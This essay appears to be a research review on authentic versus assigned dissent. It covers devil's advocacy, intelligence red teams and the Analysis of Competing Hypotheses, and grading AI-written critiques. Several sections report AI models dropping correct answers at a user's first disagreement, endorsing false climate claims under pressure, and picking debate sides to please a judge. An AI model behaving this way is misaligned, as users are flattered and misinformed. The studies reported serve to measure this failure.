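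Later summaries differ in emphasis. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude that dissent should be authentic to stimulate divergent thinking, and that role-playing is less effective. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, calls the support for devil's advocates in small groups "mixed". In theory, an advocate told to disclose what she knows should bring out the unshared facts in a hidden profile. But the extract does not strongly endorse the practice, because assigned advocates help a group far less than genuine dissenters do. The safest reading is that an assigned objection is often better than none, but that a group loses something when it replaces a real dissenter with an assigned one.

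### What a sincere objection adds

Part of the difference may be rational. A sincere objection tells the listener that somebody looked at the question and came to another conclusion, which is evidence in itself. Take the forecaster who puts the chance that the bridge will open on time at 80%, and suppose that a colleague who knows the project says she doubts it. Suppose also that this colleague would voice doubts about 60% of bridges that turn out late and 20% of bridges that open on time. Before considering any of her reasons, the forecaster should lower her estimate to

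(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%.

A devil's advocate would have objected to the schedule in either case, so the fact that he objects is not evidence. The forecaster should stay at 80% unless the content of his objection persuades her to change her estimate.

This reasoning fits the first of Nemeth's experiments better than the second. If sincerity mattered only as evidence, the devil's advocate whom everyone knew to believe her case should have done as well as the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to a role because they know that the speaker is acting and that they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. She offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiments did not test it. In the interview with Schlitz, she also suggested that someone who spends days writing a memo against their own decision comes close to authentic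 dissent. If so, the effort of finding real reasons may produce some of the benefit that she attributes to belief.

### Does an AI critic count as sincere?

A user who asks a chatbot for the best objections to a plan has assigned it a role, so on Nemeth's account the exchange should resemble devil's advocacy. Her participants also received the objections as text on a screen. Nobody seems to have run her comparison with an AI by showing everyone the same objection, but telling some people it is the system's own assessment and others that the system was assigned to make it.

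The closest test is in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults on why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after the AI argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect held up when they told 132 people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the exchange to another 131 as a debate. It also held up when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade and, in the second experiment, when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

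If motive mattered as much to AI users as it did to Nemeth's participants, announcing that the AI meant to persuade should have made it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues detected no such loss, but sincerity may still matter. They planned their group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. An AI that openly wants to persuade may also still seem to mean what it says, whereas a devil's advocate may not. In addition, Costello and colleagues measured whether people gave up a particular belief, usually one that the evidence contradicts, rather than whether they came up with more ideas. New facts can change a belief whoever supplies them, but Nemeth's scripts supplied the same content in every condition with dissent, so only the label could make a difference.

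Some people may discount an AI's contribution however it is labelled. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to agree on descriptions, and the people were less inclined to adopt wording they thought came from an AI. But that task differs from weighing an objection to one's own plan.

It is also unclear when an AI has a view it could sincerely express. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 300 questions on matters of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a stance as a belief if the model kept to it when they repeated and reworded the question. On 155 of the questions, at least one model failed this test, and the researchers discarded those questions.

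On the remaining 145, the models argued for one side or the other before an AI judge. They were more persuasive when they defended the side that matched their measured beliefs. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. This is a reason to let an AI argue against its own leaning, although human readers might judge differently. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's described personality over the one they had favoured earlier. An AI critic with the same habit would raise fewer objections to the claims its user most wanted to be true.

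Models also sometimes abandon a critical role when the statement they are supposed to attack is well supported. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Mainstream economics supports this claim, and the model endorsed it in two of five runs. The paper treats this as a failure, and it is one if the user wants the strongest case against the claim. But for a user who wants to know whether the claim is sound, the endorsement is more informative than an objection the model was told to make. If a critic is free to report that it found no serious objection, users have more reason to pay attention when it does find one.

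### Standing by an objection

Nemeth thinks a dissenter shows conviction partly by persisting. According to The Armidale Express' *conflicting points of view prove crucial*, she believes a dissenter who compromises is much less likely to make others think differently, because compromise suggests the dissent was never genuine.

Research on how minorities influence majorities supports a more careful version of this. In a task devised by the psychologist Serge Moscovici, a minority working for the experimenter describes blue slides as green. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 experiment in which Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki varied when the minority said "green". The minority had no influence when its answers followed no obvious pattern. When its answers tracked the brightness of the slides, it influenced the majority on about a fifth of trials.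 A minority can therefore vary its answers without losing influence, as long as others can see a reason for the variation.

AI models often change their answers without any such reason. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story in Global Issues, describes a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise and then with fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some models even endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement.

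Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. If all the answers were right at the start, the models eventually abandoned about a third of them, not eight in ten. They abandoned about a quarter of all the answers as soon as the user disagreed, before the user had offered any argument that could persuade them.

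The results probably vary a good deal between systems. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report gives no results by model for this test. He applied the same three kinds of pressure to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about false climate claims. No system changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four times after being told it was talking to a climate scientist. These 27 conversations can show that some current systems resist simple disagreement, but they are too few to show how often.

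Both tests concern established facts. An objection to someone's plan is usually more debatable, so it is harder for a critic to defend when the user rejects it. If an AI critic withdraws its point as soon as the user says "I don't think that's right", the user may conclude that the point was never serious, and will not have had to answer it. The user would then lose the benefit that Mill expected from defending one's view against an opponent.

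Designers can forbid an AI to give in. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an AI arguing one side was told that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". The AI devil's advocate in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) was instead instructed to agree with the others first and then present its opinion "gently". That may keep a discussion polite, but on Nemeth's account it would weaken the dissent.

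A ban on conceding creates the same problem as an order to object. If the critic defends every objection to the end, the user can't infer from its persistence which objections are good, and it will keep defending wrong ones after the user has refuted them. Its withdrawals are also uninformative if it gives up good and bad objections equally easily. A more helpful critic would hold its position against bare disagreement and give it up when it hears a good reason. Evaluators could measure this with two rates: how often the critic withdraws a valid objection when the user merely disagrees, and how often it withdraws a wrong one after the user has explained the mistake. The pressure tests on climate facts come close to measuring the first rate but don't measure the second, because every answer the researchers challenged was correct.

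## What did intelligence agencies learn from red teams and structured techniques?

For half a century, American intelligence agencies have tried to make criticism a regular part of their work. They have appointed devil's advocates, set up red teams to attack plans and analyses from outside, and trained analysts in fixed procedures for questioning their own conclusions. They made their largest efforts after failing to foresee attacks. The agencies rarely checked whether anyone's judgement had improved. Researchers have since tested the best-known procedure and mostly found that it does not make people more accurate.

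### After the October war

On 4 October 1973, American intelligence analysts wrote in a report that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, accepted that the agencies had failed more because they misinterpreted the facts than because they lacked them. He wanted a procedure that would automatically challenge a consensus.

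Colby's staff began with small trials. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of his deputies, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

The staff then interviewed senior managers, and most of them disliked having a permanent devil's advocate. Some argued that colleagues should question a draft while the analyst was still writing it. Others thought playing the role pushes people to extreme positions because everyone knows they are acting, which anticipated part of Nemeth's later criticism. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection the agencies had no reason to believe. The staff noticed that managers generally preferred the versions least likely to have any effect.

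Richard Shryock, whose office reviewed the agencies' reports, defended a more modest role for the challenger, which was to remind analysts of what they might have overlooked rather than to present dissent to policymakers. He thought a challenger would not need to know more than the analysts, as long as he did not share their preconceptions. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for the main estimates, objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume they always are.

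In February 1975 Graham's successor proposed a compromise in which the agencies would appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or where a mistake would do serious harm. No known record shows that Colby acted on it. The managers had argued mostly from experience, and a comparison of estimates written with and without a devil's advocate might have settled some of their disagreements.

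A better-known experiment followed in 1976, when outside "B teams" competed with the agencies' analysts on three questions about the Soviet military. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the analysts, and someone soon leaked it. Intelligence officers now remember the exercise mainly as an example of politicised analysis. Outside critics may not share the analysts' preconceptions, but they may have different ones.

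### Red teams and premortems

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, ordered the CIA to set up a "red cell" that would think unconventionally, and it did so within days. The cell's memos were meant to provoke thought rather than to give the agency's considered view. In March 2003, for example, the cell wrote about what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

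Unlike Colby's proposal, the Red Cell lasted, partly because it had the director's support. It was also a small unit outside the main analytic offices that worked only on selected questions, much like the versions managers had found easiest to accept in 1974. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that it changed anyone's conclusions.

The US Army began teaching red teaming in 2005 at its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* opens with a planning meeting where everyone agrees on a plan that then fails. Perhaps a junior member knew of a problem but was afraid to contradict someone senior. A red team, normally chartered by the organisation's leaders, is supposed to prevent this by questioning assumptions, bringing out missed information and developing alternatives. The handbook lists nearly 50 tools for doing so, including devil's advocacy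 to produce objections and "problem restatement" to look for alternative framings.

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed another of the tools, the premortem. The blog post *The Premortem* describes a meeting of people who know about a decision, held shortly before the organisation commits to it. They imagine that a year has passed and the plan was a disaster, and each spends five to ten minutes writing a history of what went wrong. The exercise makes pessimism part of the task, and because people write separately, they don't simply repeat the first objection they hear.

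Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But *The premortem*, a piece on Jason Collins's blog, points out that the 1989 study Klein cited did not assess the quality of the reasons. It also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons, but this is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident.

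*Improving Planning* offers better evidence from an experiment with 52 Army cadets. Their teams completed six field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. Teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they used the premortem, and they took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people used either a premortem or a worst-case scenario to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions people produced, so being asked to look for failure may matter more than how the question is asked. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) note that researchers have run few randomised experiments on such methods.

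### How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Structured analytic techniques became more common after the agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a 2004 law required agencies to use them. One of the most prominent is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. His chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, presents it as a "proven" eight-step procedure.

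The analyst lists all the hypotheses, then the evidence that bears on them. Next, she puts both into a matrix and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She rates one piece of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next, so that she does not just collect support for her favourite.

Suppose an analyst had used ACH in early October 1973 to explain why Egyptian and Syrian forces were moving. The evidence below comes from American reports of the time, but the ratings are invented.

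| Evidence | They plan to attack | They fear an Israeli attack | It is an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian forces build up near the Golan Heights | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A Syrian officer says the preparations are defensive | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Egypt's air force and navy seem to be training normally | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| A war would make little sense for Egypt now | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−4** | **−1** | **−1** |

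In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. In the fifth, she adds up only the negative ratings and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. In the sixth, she checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items. She then reports her conclusions and finally lists future events that would show whether she was right.

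In this example, ACH ranks an attack as the least likely explanation, the same mistake the agencies made. The sixth step is more helpful. The officer might have been misinformed, and the claim about Egypt's interests was only a judgement. Without those two rows, all three hypotheses score −1. The analyst still wouldn't have predicted the war, but she would have seen how much her confidence depended on two weak points.

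The scoring rule is harder to defend. The hypotheses "fear of an attack" and "exercise" tie at −1, even though the evidence supports fear much more, because positive ratings don't count toward the score. The total also depends on how readily an analyst gives a −2. Suppose five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and three count more strongly against B. An analyst who rates each of the three −2 gets −6 for B and prefers A. A more cautious colleague who rates each −1 gets −3 for B and prefers B, even if the two agree about what the evidence shows.

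### Testing ACH on analysts

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. The ACH group had just taken a course in the method, and the others took it after the experiment.

The participants read about a person picked at random from an invented region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which features the person had. They then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, in the same order, assuming that the features are independent of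 one another within each tribe.

The four estimates should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's estimates missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group and 33 for numbers chosen at random. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the ACH group's judgements as less coherent and marginally less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. ACH also didn't significantly improve the ranking of the four tribes.

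ACH did make analysts better at judging which features were useful for identifying the tribe. The correlation between their ratings and the features' real usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Without ACH, the analysts who rated the features best also identified the tribes more accurately, but in the ACH group they were no more accurate than the rest. The method seems to have helped people recognise which facts mattered without helping them combine those facts into a judgement. ACH would have looked like a clear success on a test that only measured whether analysts could pick out the important considerations.

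The experiment was an imperfect test of the method. Dhami and colleagues found that the trained analysts did not follow all of its steps, and that about 80% of the other group drew up a similar matrix without being told to. The task also exposed a known weakness of ACH, which they explain departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as the tribes did. Testing the method this way is still reasonable, because hypotheses in real intelligence work seldom start out equally likely.

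Another objection is that real analysts don't receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about six graffiti cases. Participants judged whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist, based on background checks that used words such as "likely" and on informants graded for reliability. They had first said what probability each of these terms meant to them, so the researchers could compare each person's conclusions with those Bayes' theorem would give using that person's own numbers.

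Karvetski and Mandel found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave no advantage on any of several tests of coherence. People who used it also tended to rate evidence as favouring whichever hypothesis it mentioned, even when it supported both equally. For example, if a suspect must be either a gang member or a street artist, a 50% chance that he is a gang member is also a 50% chance that he is a street artist. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

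The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people playing analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their judgements became less coherent, and they were no more accurate than a control group. ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. An AI critic that restates one objection in several forms could similarly lead its users to count it more than once.

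Two studies from 2024 looked at ACH's assumptions rather than the full procedure. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between hypotheses after reading the evidence in one of three layouts. Those who saw ACH's matrix, with hypotheses in columns, were at least as inclined to rely on supporting evidence alone as to consider contrary evidence. When the hypotheses were in rows, most people considered contrary evidence. The second study tested whether analysts tend to rely on supporting evidence alone, the bias ACH is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, 66% made choices consistent with weighing evidence on both sides, and 19% seemed to show the bias.

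### Reviews and remedies

Reviewers disagree about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation based partly on a sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which undercuts the most distinctive part of ACH. An experiment supported this conclusion, but it had only 21 participants, all graduate students.

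Later reviewers still accepted brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not ACH. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgement and may harm it, though parts of it might help. This conclusion deserves more weight because it rests on direct tests of the method, several of which came after the dissertation. However, David Mandel co-wrote the review and had worked on several of the experiments, so it is not independent.

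In the experiment with the tribes, simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH. The researchers replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the groups. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging the estimates of just three analysts produced much of that gain.

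Part of the gain was mechanical, because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, and it did not do this for random numbers. Neither adjustment gave anyone a new consideration. Evaluators should therefore compare an AI critic with simple corrections like these, as well as with no help.

### More outcomes, but better judgement?

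Accuracy may be the wrong standard for techniques meant to widen an analyst's view. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) looked for signs of a wider view in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot study for the research organisation RAND. They read 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014, of which 18 used or mentioned a structured technique.

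| Reports | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The reports that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than those that didn't, which tended to predict a single outcome and assume that current trends would continue. One CIA assessment identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, set out the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if it was wrong. Another forecast slow growth for an ideological movement but described four developments that could greatly speed or slow its spread.

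The study by Artner and colleagues is modest evidence that structured techniques widen thinking. The most common technique was writing alternative scenarios, and a report built on scenarios will contain several outcomes almost by definition. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for topics that were already uncertain. To show that a technique brought out something new, researchers would need to know what the same analysts would have written without it. Artner and colleagues offered the study as a demonstration of how a larger review could work.

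They did not examine whether the broader reports were more accurate. That would have required knowing how events turned out, and a careless scoring system can reward analysts for making easy predictions. In interviews in 2014, Artner and colleagues found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies did not fund a continuation of the study. In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques.

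Considering more outcomes can even make predictions worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that a vivid story makes an unlikely outcome feel more likely. For example, a forecaster might think of six new reasons for delay and give each a 10% probability. That leaves only 40% for the bridge opening on time, even if the six reasons together should get only 20%.

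Defenders reply that such tests miss the purpose of the techniques. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson point out that agencies use scenarios to describe futures policymakers may face, not to predict which one will happen. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of analysis to the work of a football scout, who helps the coach prepare for the other team rather than forecasting the winner. Defenders also value the written record, which lets others see how an analyst reached a conclusion. Most of the experiments tested people working alone, although the techniques are often meant for groups.

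These replies have some force. In the experiment with the tribes, the researchers supplied all four hypotheses and all the evidence, so the early steps of ACH, which are supposed to widen the search, had nothing to add. The experiment therefore could not test whether ACH would have led an analyst in 1973 to take an attack seriously. But ACH also ranks hypotheses by likelihood, and it is fair to test whether those rankings are accurate. If the main benefit is preparation, researchers could measure that too. They could randomly assign some analysts to use a technique, then check whether their reports contained more of the possibilities that later mattered and whether readers had planned for them.

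## How can the objections themselves be graded?

Experiments on people, like those on intelligence analysts, usually show whether a whole procedure helped rather than which objections were good. Evaluators can learn more about the objections by grading the text of each one on whether it is true and how much it damages the position it attacks. The grade doesn't depend on who reads the objection or how they react, so evaluators can compare thousands of AI-written objections on one scale.

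The most detailed attempt to grade objections is a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, who argued that people can grade arguments on conceptual questions even when they can't agree on the answers. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory and politics. The researchers adapted 168 of the positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. AI models wrote about half of the critiques.

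### Strength times centrality

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
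| Dead weight | How much of the text does nothing for the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

An example adapted from the rubric shows how centrality and strength work. Suppose a village council expects to get a new doctor because it has made offers to two candidates, each with an independent 50% chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is 75%. A critic attacks the claim that one of them, Dr Hall, will accept. If Dr Hall were certain to refuse, the chance of getting a doctor would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%, so the critique's centrality is 1/3. But suppose the critic's evidence only lowers Dr Hall's chance of accepting from 50% to 20%. That is a three-fifths reduction, so the critique's strength is 0.6. Strength times centrality is 0.2, which matches the one-fifth fall in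 the chance of getting a doctor, from 75% to 60%.

Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength because raters often divide the same verdict differently between the two scores. For example, one position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. A critique might say that approval voting is bad because it violates an extremely important requirement. Approval voting does violate it, but the requirement hardly matters. One rater might say that the critique attacks the heart of the position and mostly fails, and give it 1 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. Another might say that it proves something minor, and give it 0.2 for centrality and 1 for strength. The product is 0.2 either way. The researchers therefore don't try to settle disagreements about either score alone, though they found that thinking about the two separately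 helps raters.

Raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall score. Bad arguments don't usually reduce the product. A critique with nine failed arguments and one successful one gets the same product as the successful one alone, although its correctness score falls and its overall score may fall too. That makes sense if the question is whether the position survives the critique, but it is less helpful to a reader who has to work out which of the ten arguments is the good one.

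Raters also give appeals to authority a strength score of 0. A critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, would get 0 if its only point were that most philosophers reject the view. But hearing this might reasonably make a reader less confident in dualism, just as the forecaster became less confident when a knowledgeable colleague doubted the bridge schedule. The rubric measures only the quality of a critique's argument, so it misses other evidence the critique may provide.

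### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that you can't get an "ought" from an "is", meaning that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to give a counterexample, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like statements of fact, and the conclusion follows from them.

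According to one critique, the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone could accept the report and still believe that Bertie should stay single. The objection sounds right because the word "ought" does appear in the premise. Three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if the objection were sound. They gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall.

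A better critique is that the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true contains an "ought". For the argument to work, that claim has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a bold moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1 overall.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Its written reasoning included the fact that the premise describes a belief, but still ended with the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors on the dataset but consider it fairly typical in kind, because the model reached its verdict after little reasoning. They found that techniques such as showing a model rated examples first can prevent some of these errors by making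 it reason more thoroughly.

The bad critique might still help a student who hears it. She could reread the premise about Bertie, see that it only reports a belief, and look for the hidden "ought" elsewhere. She would have learned from the critique what to look for, even though it was wrong about where to find it. None of the seven scores would reflect this. Under the rubric, a critique with no correct claims always gets 0 for strength, whatever its readers go on to discover.

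### Testing the graders

*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the researchers' release note, reports that experts need at least several minutes to grade each critique, and sometimes more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version of the dataset would take about 240 hours. Developers who want to test thousands of objections therefore need AI graders, and they can use the dataset to check how closely an AI's ratings match the experts'.

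Graders can be scored by the average squared gap between their ratings and the experts', but this measure rewards hedging. Suppose the experts rated every critique either 0 or 1, and a grader could tell which rating was right 80% of the time. Its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it answered 0.2 or 0.8, even though it would be no better at telling the critiques apart. On this measure, only a few of the leading 2025 models beat a grader that gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

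Cooper and colleagues therefore also test whether a model ranks critiques in the same order as an expert. They take every pair of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the model rates the expert's preferred critique higher, the difference between the expert's two overall scores if it rates the other one higher, and half that difference if it rates them equally. They average these penalties over the pairs for each position, then over all positions.

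For example, suppose an expert scores three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model swaps the best two but still puts the worst one last. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, so its loss is 0.4/3, or 0.13. If it had rated the best two equally, its loss would have been 0.2/3, or 0.07. If it had reversed the whole order, its loss would have been (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3, or 0.53. Confusing a good critique with a terrible one therefore adds much more to the loss than confusing two of similar quality, where the expert's own preference may be mostly noise.

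The best 2025 model, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4, 0.158 for the older GPT-3.5 and 0.173 for random guessing. Since random guessing gets about half the pairs wrong, a grader that reversed every pair would have an average loss of about 0.35. The researchers also compared ten pairs of similar models with and without "thinking", the long private reasoning that developers train models to do before they answer. Thinking improved the ranking in six pairs, worsened it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were small. The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy.

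Newer models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post about the same dataset, reports a loss of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it rated immediately. The test was small and used different critiques, so the improvement over GPT-5 is only approximate. In 2025, the researchers told every model to think step by step before rating, so their comparison measured only what built-in thinking added to those instructions. The gain from reasoning in the later test therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 result.

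The dataset has also grown, to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests, of consistency and of decision theory. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 points out of 100. The highest possible score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are too noisy for any model to match perfectly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the index's critique section now uses the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. That section's scores therefore can't be compared with the ranking losses from 2025.

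All these results show how well models judge objections, but an AI critic also has to write them. Cooper and colleagues describe a way to test this. The model under test writes a new critique of a position that already has, say, three rated ones. A second model reads the rubric and the rated critiques, then grades the new one. The researchers report that these grades are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include them yet.

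Outsiders can't easily reproduce the published scores because they must ask for access to the data. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a subset with 763 human-written critiques, but the instructions behind the published results were unavailable, so its researchers wrote their own. They warn that only the differences between their own models are meaningful.

### Whose ratings, and whose style?

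Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and other raters covered far fewer, so a model with a low loss has mostly learned to match Cooper's ratings. This matters because earlier work suggests that experts often disagree about arguments. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a 2017 study by Wachsmuth and colleagues in which seven raters assessed the quality of arguments. Their agreement was at most 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

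Cooper and colleagues report closer agreement, though on a different scale. They combine the gaps between two raters' scores, giving half the weight to the overall score, a fifth to strength times centrality and the rest to the other scores. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, the average gap was 0.139, compared with 0.208 between Cooper and GPT-5. Two other colleagues' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

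The researchers then had four to six people independently rate about 50 randomly chosen critiques and discuss them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs, and the raters resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still came to agree closely about how strong the critique was. This is better evidence than the researchers' general remarks about philosophy that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. But the raters were colleagues who had discussed the critiques at length, and other groups of experts might settle on different ratings.

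One remaining dispute was about the position that only interference by other people makes someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The critique's overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on whether the rater shared that intuition. A wider range of raters would show how common each reaction is, but *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed argument datasets and found that the raters they describe are not very diverse. It also found that the datasets disclose little about who did the rating, though Cooper and colleagues do name their raters.

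Writing style is another problem, because the raters could often tell who had written a critique even though they weren't told. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. A grader could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style, without assessing the argument.

Some graders have the opposite bias and overrate AI prose. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. An open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the 58 critiques written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. Part of the difference may be because the researchers deliberately added some model-written critiques that AI graders had overrated.

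After the researchers trained Qwen on the expert ratings, it gave none of the bad critiques such a high score. They then had the critiques reworded to test whether it had only learned to give a certain style low scores. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, so it had not simply memorised the original wording. It might still have relied on some cue that survives rewording, such as the kind of point that models tend to make.

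### Objections that come with a witness

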